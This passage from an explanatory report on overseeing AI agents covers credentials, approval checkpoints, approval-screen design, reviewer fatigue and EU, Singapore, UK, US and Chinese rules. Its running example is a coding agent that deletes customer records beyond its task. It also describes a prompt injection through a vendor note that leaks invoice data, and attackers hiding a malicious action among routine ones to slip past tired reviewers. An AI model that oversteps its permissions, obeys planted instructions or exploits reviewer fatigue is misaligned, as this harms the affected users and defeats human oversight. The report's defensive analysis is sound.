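If the coding agent logs in as the engineer, the database can't give it fewer rights than she has, and the log will show her name beside its deletions. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically. A central system should issue and track these identities, and records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person. The organisation should also tie each identity to an accountable party, which IMDA says can be a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A named person seems better, because everyone in a department can assume that a colleague is responsible, and a supervising agent can't be responsible.

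As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent permissions that they lack themselves. Otherwise an employee who may not look at salaries could ask an agent to look them up. This rule sets a maximum, which is too permissive as a default. An engineer may have good reason to delete customer records now and then, but that doesn't mean her agent needs to be able to.

Current identity systems mostly assume a single individual with fixed rights, and IMDA acknowledges that they work poorly for an agent that serves several people. Suppose the engineer and the finance director share the shop's agent in a chat channel. If it has both people's permissions, the engineer can obtain financial data through it. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. If it has only the permissions they share, it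 is of little use to the director. The software could switch permissions with each request, but the agent's memory might still carry figures from the director's conversation into the engineer's. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) argues for granting high-risk authority only when a step requires it and is authorised, which reduces the problem but doesn't settle whose authorisation counts.

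How to limit sub-agents is also unsolved. IMDA wants an agent's authority to be non-transferable in general, yet an agent that starts sub-agents has to give them some means of acting. The software could issue each sub-agent its own narrower credential, but it would have to work out what each subtask needs, and every action in the log would have to be traceable to a person.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. If one agent can read customer records and another can email outsiders, the two together can leak those records. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining such combinations across a whole organisation at the design stage, to find which need narrower permissions or approval requirements.

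### The coding agent before and after

The shop can now limit its coding agent. The left column of the table lists what the agent could do when it deleted the older customer records, with some plausible details filled in.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Source code** | It reads and edits everything, and can release changes to customers. | It reads everything and edits a separate copy. It cannot release. |
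| **Production database** | It reads, edits and deletes any record. | It reads a copy that leaves out names and payment details. It cannot write. |
| **Shell commands** | It runs them on the engineer's laptop, which holds production passwords. | It runs them in a sandbox with a test database and no production passwords. |
| **Network** | It can contact any address. | It can contact the repository and an approved list of software libraries. |
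| **Identity** | It uses the engineer's login, which never expires. | It has its own login, which names her as responsible and expires at the end of the day. |

With the permissions on the right, the agent can't delete customer records, release a faulty fix, use the engineer's passwords or email customers. This assumes that the administrator set everything up correctly and that the agent can't break out of the sandbox.

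The agent can still misdiagnose the fault, or write code with an error that a colleague overlooks and releases. It can copy customer data into the repository, where more people will see it. It can also write a script that deletes the duplicate records and recommend that the engineer run it. Her account can still delete records, so the safety of the order histories would again depend on whether she reads the script.

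### What tight limits cost

The limits also leave the engineer to deal with the duplicates, which the original agent could have handled by itself. Whenever the restricted agent needs a library that isn't on the approved list, it fails or waits for an administrator. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring such drawbacks, including wrongly blocked legitimate actions, the burden on users and delays, alongside the share of attacks that a limit prevents.

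Some agents are useful mainly because they have wide access to information. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company whose case IMDA describes, gives its internal agents as much information as possible so that they can, for example, warn engineers that a planned upgrade might disrupt a marketing campaign. The company's first agent for outsiders gets only curated data, because strangers might try to manipulate the agent.

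Users who find limits inconvenient are tempted to widen them. In a thread on Replit's user forum, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepted the reasons for separate databases but found them "a little annoying" during active development and asked how to go back. A reply suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would recreate the arrangement in which Lemkin lost his data. A few forum posts don't show how common this is, but the temptation is understandable, since users face the inconvenience every day and may never have an accident.

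The shop might do better to build a narrower tool. If duplicate records turn up every week, a developer could write a function that moves the order history to the newer record and archives the older one for ninety days. The agent could then finish the repair, and someone could undo a wrong merge. Writing the function might take a day or two, which is worthwhile only for a task the shop expects to repeat. For a risky action nobody planned for, the shop has to choose between blocking it and letting a person decide.

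## When should an agent stop for human approval, and what should the human see?

A company that lets a person decide on an agent's risky actions has to specify in the software which actions those are. If the list is too short, the agent will do damage without asking, but a long list will produce so many requests that the people approving them will soon stop reading.

### Four triggers

IMDA's framework suggests four triggers for a checkpoint: high stakes, irreversibility, atypical behaviour and limits that users set. High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data and making the final decision in a medical or legal case. At the online shop, a change to the code that charges customers' cards would be high-stakes even though a developer could restore the old code in a minute, because the shop might overcharge thousands of people before anyone noticed. Irreversible actions include payments,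 messages to other people and permanent deletions. The coding agent's deletion of customer records is both high-stakes and irreversible.

An atypical action may be a reason to stop even if that type of action is usually harmless. IMDA's examples are an agent that opens a database outside its area of work and one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. This trigger depends on a record of normal behaviour, so it is weak when an agent is new. It also won't catch a mistake that the agent makes every day.

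Users can add limits, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount, but they don't seem to be very good at writing them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote standing rules with people who answered a request for each action. Among the first 94 participants, standing rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval did. Only 16 of them wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain (95% interval 10 to 40 points), but the direction is fairly clear. It seems safer to let users tighten the organisation's triggers than to rely on them to write the whole list.

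### Forms of checkpoint

The simplest checkpoint is a permission prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the announcement of its browser-using agent, said Operator should ask before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, had a similar yes-or-no confirmation. It also had a "return of control", in which the agent paused and handed the proposed tool call to the customer's software. A clerk could then correct the details before the call ran, for example by reducing a refund from $80 to $60.

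A person can also approve a whole plan before the agent starts. IMDA says letting the person edit the plan may be more productive than offering only yes or no. People seem to engage more with plans than with permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more danger, because a plan gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Plan approval would not have saved the shop's order histories either, because the agent wrote its plan before it found the duplicate records, so the plan could not have mentioned deleting them. For plan approval to work, the software has to ask again when the plan changes.

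Operator also had a "watch mode", in which the user had to supervise the agent actively on sensitive sites such as email. In "takeover mode", the agent gave the browser back to the user to enter passwords and payment details, and did not record what they typed. OpenAI trained Operator to decline some tasks outright, including banking transactions and decisions on job applications. Claude Code has comparable "hard denies". Its automated check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do so must leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

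Most of these forms of checkpoint have survived changes to the products. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn in favour of ChatGPT Work and a cloud browser. The withdrawn product's help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, still describes confirmations, refusals, watch mode and takeover. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, still has a section on user confirmations during computer use. Amazon closed Bedrock Agents to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can keep using it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* directs developers to a successor, AgentCore, where they define a tool for return of control and other human checks. When the agent calls the tool, the software pauses and passes the request to the developer's program, which must show it to a person.

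Operator's confirmations depended on the model requesting them, a weakness that users could easily miss. When OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model in 2025, the agent asked for confirmation in 94% of test cases, up from 92%, and in every financial transaction tested. That is a good rate for trained behaviour, but in the other 6% of cases the user had no chance to refuse. A stop enforced by the surrounding software avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model to ask.

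### What a request has to show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 of them. The prompts showed commands and left users to work out the effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but it runs whatever code is in the script, so users who haven't opened the script are approving code they haven't seen.

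A useful request states the exact action, its target, its consequences and whether anyone can undo it. It should also repeat the user's original instruction, so the reviewer can compare it with the action. For the shop's deletion, the request might contain the following, with invented figures.

| | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| **Her instruction** | Find out why some customers no longer get receipts, and fix it. |
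| **Exact action** | Delete 1,840 customer records. The full command is one click away. |
| **Target** | The production database, not the test copy. |
| **Consequences** | 6,200 past orders belong to these records and will disappear with them. |
| **Can it be undone?** | Only from last night's backup, which would lose today's orders. |

An engineer who reads the fourth row will probably refuse approval. If she saw only the command, she would need to remember how the database links orders to customers.

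The last row matters because two actions of the same type can carry very different risks. Deleting a file is trivial if the repository holds another copy and serious if it doesn't. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action, so people don't have to treat all deletions alike.

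IMDA advises keeping requests short and clear, without long logs or raw data, and adding useful information such as the risk or a confidence score. It cites Tencent's CodeBuddy, which puts a plain-language explanation beside a complex command. In one example, the user reads that the command will create a compressed backup and leave the original database unmodified. This is much easier to judge than the command itself, if the explanation is right. If the agent's own model writes it, the explanation may repeat the agent's mistake. The shop's agent would probably have described its command as removing duplicates, which is true but leaves out the orders. The row about 6,200 orders should therefore come from a query that separate software runs on the database. A confidence score has the same problem, since the agent could have reported high confidence that the deletion was part of the repair.

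The software must also run exactly what the person approved. If the agent changes the command after the engineer clicks, it runs something she never approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes binding each approval to a specific effect, and warns that approval protects only the effects it covers. It also advises against skipping a prompt just because the agent's software labels a call as user-requested, since that label may be wrong.

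### When nobody answers, or the answer is no

IMDA recommends that the software deny an action by default when supervisors are unreachable, or when the action is new and no approval policy covers it. This default is safer because the engineer can still approve the deletion in the morning if the software wrongly holds it back overnight, but she may be unable to undo it if the software wrongly lets it run. An agent that proceeds after a timeout also makes its user wait for no added protection.

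The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, records that the agent could sometimes continue without the feedback it had asked for, although it needed user input for certain tasks, such as checking out a shopping basket. Continuing is reasonable when the question is about the format of a report, but an agent should treat silence as refusal when it asks to make a payment or delete something. When doing nothing is the dangerous choice, as with an agent that shuts down overheating equipment, the company has to decide on the safe action in advance.

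Default refusal can stall a long task over a trivial question when no one is available to answer. The software can reduce the delay by queueing the request and letting the agent continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

A refusal needs a clear scope too. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. If the engineer refuses the deletion command, the agent might write a script that overwrites the same records with blanks. Blocking only the original command would not prevent this, so her refusal has to cover any command that would destroy the records.

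### Approving an outcome instead of a step

Even an exact description of a single action may not show that it completes a forbidden workflow. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer can see that the action is forbidden only by knowing that the file came from the raw invoices and that the user limited the auditor to summary totals.

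Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's restriction word for word and shows the exact pending action. It also combines the action with the relevant history in one statement, which begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Each claim links to the recorded events behind it. The facts come from separate monitoring software that tracks which files the agent made from which data, never from the agent's own account. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to decide whether it is one.

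A test with 80 unpaid volunteers compared the ledger with three other screens, with 20 volunteers using each screen. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
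| Details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger, with the same facts as the full log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, its rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 points lower, with an interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. On violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the ledger and the log did equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each. The more useful comparison, between a bare prompt and a full account, suggests that many bad approvals happen because the reviewer lacks the facts. However, real reviewers rarely face a stream in which half the requests are harmful, so they would probably be less suspicious.

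The ledger also depends on its monitor. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When the monitor could block actions, one agent did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks, down from 104. A second agent gave similar results. The full monitor detected 86% of the violations that built up over several actions, but only 20% without its memory of earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could cause automation bias, and they have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice one.

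### When is asking worth the cost?

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of causing harm, and the harm would cost *L*. Without a checkpoint, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the company pays *c* for the interruption, and the reviewer stops a harmful action with probability *d*, the catch rate. The expected cost is then *c* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*). Asking is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

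The table applies this to the shop. The probabilities and losses are invented, and *c* is $2 for about a minute of the engineer's time. *d* is 17%, the share of dangerous commands that testers in an Anthropic experiment blocked early in a session.

| Action | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* × *d* | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.01% | $100 | Less than 1 cent | No |
| Edit a separate copy of the code | 2% | $200 | $0.68 | No |
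| Delete customer records | 1% | $50,000 | $85 | Yes |

The code edit is twice as likely to go wrong as the deletion, but it doesn't justify an approval prompt because a mistake costs little to fix. A prompt before the deletion would be worthwhile even if the engineer caught only 5% of harmful requests, since asking would still save $25. But a checkpoint can be worth its cost and still protect very little, and here asking removes only $85 of the deletion's $500 expected loss.

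The formula leaves out the chance that reviewers refuse a harmless action. If they do so with probability *f*, and each wrong refusal causes a loss of *B*, then (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* should be added to *c* on the right-hand side. This term can matter, because volunteers who used the ledger refused about 14% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for those who saw a short description.

A long task raises the further question of how often to check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, treat this as a problem of saving the user's time. In their model, every step after a mistake is also wrong. When a user finds a bad result at a check, they go back to the last verified step, look for the first error and correct it, and then wait while the agent redoes the work. If the user last verified step *i* and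 the next check comes at step *j*, the expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *t*<sub>confirm</sub> + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [*t*<sub>diagnose</sub> + *t*<sub>correct</sub> + *t*<sub>redo</sub> + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* between *i* and *j* where the first error could be, and *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *k*. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the best places to check. Checking more often adds confirmation time but reduces searching and repeated work.

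Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping baskets, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, it cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. The schedule saved about 29% of the time when the agent made an early error and almost none when the error came in the middle, but tasks took 4.5% longer when it came late. Each check was also quicker because people had fewer steps to review.

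This method suits scheduling checks on a shopping basket but would protect a database poorly, because the model counts only time and treats a permanent deletion as no worse than the minutes spent redoing the work. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent is. Their model also assumes that a user who checks will find the error (*d* = 1). In their preliminary study with eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

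### The reviewer's limited attention

The catch rate also depends on how many requests came before. In Anthropic's experiment, it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the decline was steady, each prompt lowered it by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. At that rate, each unnecessary prompt before the shop's deletion, which has an expected loss of $500, would reduce the expected savings from review by about $1.20, in addition to the $2 cost of the interruption.

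Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer whose reliability *r* depends on the number of earlier requests, ℓ:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it levels off at 20% after 65 requests. Turan applied this formula to 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. An AI model scored each action's risk, and actions above a chosen score went to the simulated reviewer.

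| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking about everything is less safe than asking about roughly two-thirds. As Turan points out, this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The table shows that a tiring reviewer can make extra checkpoints harmful, but nobody has fitted the curve to real people, so a company shouldn't take 64% as a target. A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* also found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

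Choosing which actions matter is difficult, partly because people disagree about risk. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in three roles, and the pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe while the cautious one called only 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated, so the spread among real people may differ. An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's model, after 50 routine actions, the malicious action got through 40% of the time under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, but never under a policy that sent 26%.

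A simple calculation with real catch rates shows how much a filter might help. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, a few of them harmful, and a person must approve all 100. If the reviewer works at the late-session catch rate throughout, the checkpoint stops 5% of the harmful actions. Reviewers do better at the start, but even one who caught 17% in the first 50 requests and 5% in the rest would average only 11% if the harmful actions were spread evenly.

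Now suppose a filter sends the reviewer only suspicious actions, which include an assumed 90% of the harmful ones. If the filter sends few enough requests to keep the reviewer fresh, the reviewer catches 17% of the harmful actions it sends, and the checkpoint stops 0.90 × 0.17, or about 15%, of all harmful actions.

That is three times as good as 5%, but about 85% of the harmful actions still go ahead, most of them with a person's approval. A perfect filter would raise the share stopped only to 17%. Doubling the fresh reviewer's catch rate would raise it to about 31% with the same imperfect filter.

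## What do laws and official frameworks require?

Most current rules require a company to have a person oversee an AI system, but only partly require that this person prevents harm.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, classifies AI systems by risk and sets special requirements for those it calls high-risk. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

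Suppose the online shop buys an agent that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs and emails the rejections. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the provider must design the agent in a way that lets the shop's hiring manager oversee it. The left column of the table summarizes the list in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as amended to 27 July 2026.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What it might mean for the hiring manager |
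|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the agent reads scanned documents badly, and notices if it rejects everyone who sent one. |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she is likely to accept the agent's ranking without checking it. |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 predicts good work or only a close match with the job advertisement. |
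| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She interviews someone the agent ranked last. |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She halts the agent before it sends more rejections. |

Article 14 doesn't generally require a checkpoint. The agent may send its rejections without the manager's approval, as long as she can monitor it, stop it and reverse its decisions "as appropriate and proportionate". Such oversight is harder to arrange for an agent than for software that only gives advice. If she stops the agent after 200 of 400 emails, she can write to the rejected applicants again, but some may have taken other jobs by then. The provider would have to work out what a "safe state" is for a half-finished task.

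Article 14 of the AI Act names a particular cognitive bias, automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but its requirement is modest. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and a warning on the screen might be enough to do that. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk directly instead of requiring awareness of it. Their objection seems right for the hiring manager, because the provider can warn her about automation bias, but the shop decides how many applications she has to review in a morning.

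The deployer has its own duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the article before the 2026 amendments. If the manager needed a director's permission to overrule the agent, she would probably lack the required authority. The shop must also monitor the agent, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system. But the article lets the deployer organise its own resources and sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee.

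Article 14 requires a checkpoint for only one use, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a list of wanted people. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The second person helps most if they haven't seen the first person's answer, since otherwise they may simply agree with their colleague as well as with the machine. A large exception removes this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and a false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

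Article 14 of the Act requires a design that people can oversee "effectively", with the stated aim of preventing or minimising risks. A regulator could use that wording against a provider whose approval screen hides the facts a reviewer needs. However, the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how many they do catch. A shop with a trained, authorised and well-supported manager could plausibly comply even if she missed most of the agent's mistakes.

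### When an agent is high-risk

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, though it calls its regulatory thinking on agents preliminary. An agent is therefore high-risk under the same conditions as any other AI system.

The Act classes an agent as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the agent is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo a third-party assessment under EU product-safety law listed in the Act. The second is when its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education, credit and other essential services, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Autonomy isn't a criterion in either case. The shop's coding agent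 could delete every customer's order history, but it would not be high-risk, because repairing a shop's software isn't on the Annex III list. Article 14 would therefore not apply to it.

Many agents have no single purpose, which makes "intended purpose" hard to apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. On this reading, a general office agent sold as able to handle "any task" could be high-risk from the start. Deployers can also take on a provider's duties by changing an agent's purpose. If the shop bought an agent only to answer customers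 and then used it to rank job applicants, it could have to meet the provider's obligations itself.

The European Commission reasons in the same draft that a person's involvement can't change what a system is for, so the recruitment agent stays high-risk even if the manager approves every rejection. Some minor tasks, such as narrow procedural or preparatory work, are exempt, and the human's role can help show that a task qualifies. Systems that profile people can't use these exemptions. A provider also can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the work among several agents. If one agent extracts applicants' qualifications, another scores them and a third drafts the rejections, the Commission would treat the three as one system when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

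Without these rules, a company could avoid the Act's duties by hiring someone just to click "approve". But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The dates, and the missing standards

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus delayed Article 14 without changing its wording. Systems already on the market do not have to comply until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities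 must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Some other parts of the Act already apply to agents. It prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Since 2 August 2026, its transparency rules have also applied to systems that interact with people or generate content. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk", a designation that brings extra duties for the model's provider. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other laws that providers of agents must consider alongside the Act, including the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive.

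One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and formally published for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

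The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published an English version in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October. Its table of contents lists one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. If the testing clause stays in the final version, it could require more of providers than Article 14's wording does, because a test can show that overseers who know about the bias still follow wrong advice. For remote biometric identification, the draft has clauses on keeping reviewers independent and on technically preventing unreviewed matches from getting through. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which will matter for agents that act faster than anyone can read.

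Laux and Ruschemeier proposed that harmonised standards refer to the state of research on automation bias. This seems sensible, because standards bodies can revise a test method more easily than the EU can amend a law. Until the standard is final, providers have to rely on other guidance. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, has a practical guideline on Article 14, and the Commission plans further guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements.

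### Singapore's framework

Singapore wrote its framework specifically for agents. Its digital development minister, Josephine Teo, launched version 1.0 at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The press release from her ministry, MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary and has no penalties. Most of its advice lists things that organisations "should consider".

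The advice has four dimensions. Organisations should assess and limit the risks before deployment, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable people to use agents responsibly. The triggers for checkpoints come under human accountability. IMDA acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale, so it advises combining human approval at important steps with automated monitoring.

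Version 1.0 warned of automation bias, and version 1.5 added safeguards against it, such as tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take. It recommends training reviewers on common agent failures and making sure they have the expertise to judge the work. For example, someone who has an agent write software because they can't program would struggle to review the code. IMDA also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain what it did, so even a careful reader can be misled. For high-risk actions, a company can require a written justification before the reviewer approves or refuses.

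IMDA addresses more directly than the AI Act whether oversight works, and advises organisations to audit it regularly. But this advice is voluntary, and it includes no figure for how many bad approvals would be too many.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

In the United States, the main federal guidance is also voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, before agents were in wide use. It calls for organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. In early 2026 NIST requested comments on agent security, published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, and started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. This work is more about what an agent can access, and on whose authority, than about whether the person approving its actions is paying attention.

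The UK regulates decisions about people, whatever technology is used. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Restrictions are tighter when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

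A British employer whose manager is meaningfully involved in every rejection avoids the UK duties that come with solely automated decisions, whereas an EU employer would still have a high-risk system under the AI Act. The British employer therefore has a reason to describe a hurried click as meaningful involvement. The word "meaningful" is there to prevent that, but it describes the reviewer's part in the decision, so a manager who studies an application for ten minutes and overlooks the agent's error has still been meaningfully involved.

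China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, gives people a comparable right. They can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects their rights and interests, and can refuse one made solely by automated means. This right covers decisions an agent makes about people, but not actions such as deleting a company's database.

The 2023 version of the US military's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop for each attack. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the type of target, the area and the duration before launching a weapon that then selects targets itself. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review certain weapons before the military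 develops and fields them. It therefore requires more proof than most civilian rules, although the proof concerns the whole weapon system and "appropriate" remains a matter of judgement.

The table compares the legal force of these instruments with what each demands.

| Instrument | Binding on whom? | What it demands of human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | A design that allows effective oversight, and competent people to carry it out. No measured result. |
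| **Singapore's framework** | Nobody | Human approval at important steps, and regular audits of whether it works. |
| **NIST's risk framework** | Nobody | Oversight processes that the organisation defines, assesses and documents. |
| **UK data law** | Organisations that make significant decisions about people using personal data | Human intervention on request, unless a human was already meaningfully involved. |
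| **China's data law** | Organisations that handle personal information | A right to refuse significant decisions made without a human. |
| **Directive 3000.09** | The US Department of Defense | Room for "appropriate" human judgement, with testing and senior review of the weapon. |

### The case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made the best-known argument against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. The research he reviewed suggests that people mostly can't, and that they follow bad advice and often overrule good advice. Green concludes that requiring human oversight provides little protection but makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. An agency can answer its critics by pointing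 to the human overseer, and whether it should use the algorithm at all gets less attention.

A simple calculation shows how this could make things worse. Suppose a reviewer stops a share *d* of an agent's harmful actions, and the reviewer's presence persuades the company to give the agent more risky work, increasing it by a share *g*. Total harm then changes by a factor of (1 + *g*) × (1 − *d*), so it rises if

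*g* > *d* / (1 − *d*)

In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate was 17% early in the sessions and 5% late in them. At 17%, the checkpoint increases total harm if it leads the company to expand the agent's risky work by more than about 20%. At 5%, an expansion of just over 5% is enough. The formula ignores any benefits of the extra work, and nobody seems to have measured *g*. But a company could plausibly give an agent access to its production database only because an engineer will approve the changes, and *g* would then be very large.

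Green's evidence mostly concerns people who receive a prediction or recommendation, such as a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Reviewing a database command is a different task, and people may do it better if the screen shows what the command will do. His argument also applies less to the AI Act than to many of the policies he examined. The Act treats oversight as one requirement among several, particularly for risks that remain after the others are met, and a provider can't skip the others by adding human oversight.

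In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident, blame falls on the nearest human, even if that person had little control. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, and Elish argues that this obscured how automation had shaped the situation they faced.

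The engineer at the online shop is in a similar position. If she approves the deletion of the customer records, the log records her name, but not that the prompt omitted the order histories or that it was her sixtieth prompt that day. Singapore's framework could add to the problem, since it holds both the deploying organisations and "the humans who oversee them" accountable for agents' actions. A case study in the same document suggests a fairer division of responsibility. PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, and staff check the drafts before using them. A separate "use case owner" is accountable for ensuring appropriate oversight, and would therefore have to answer for it if the staff had too little time to check.

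### What the critics' opponents can reply

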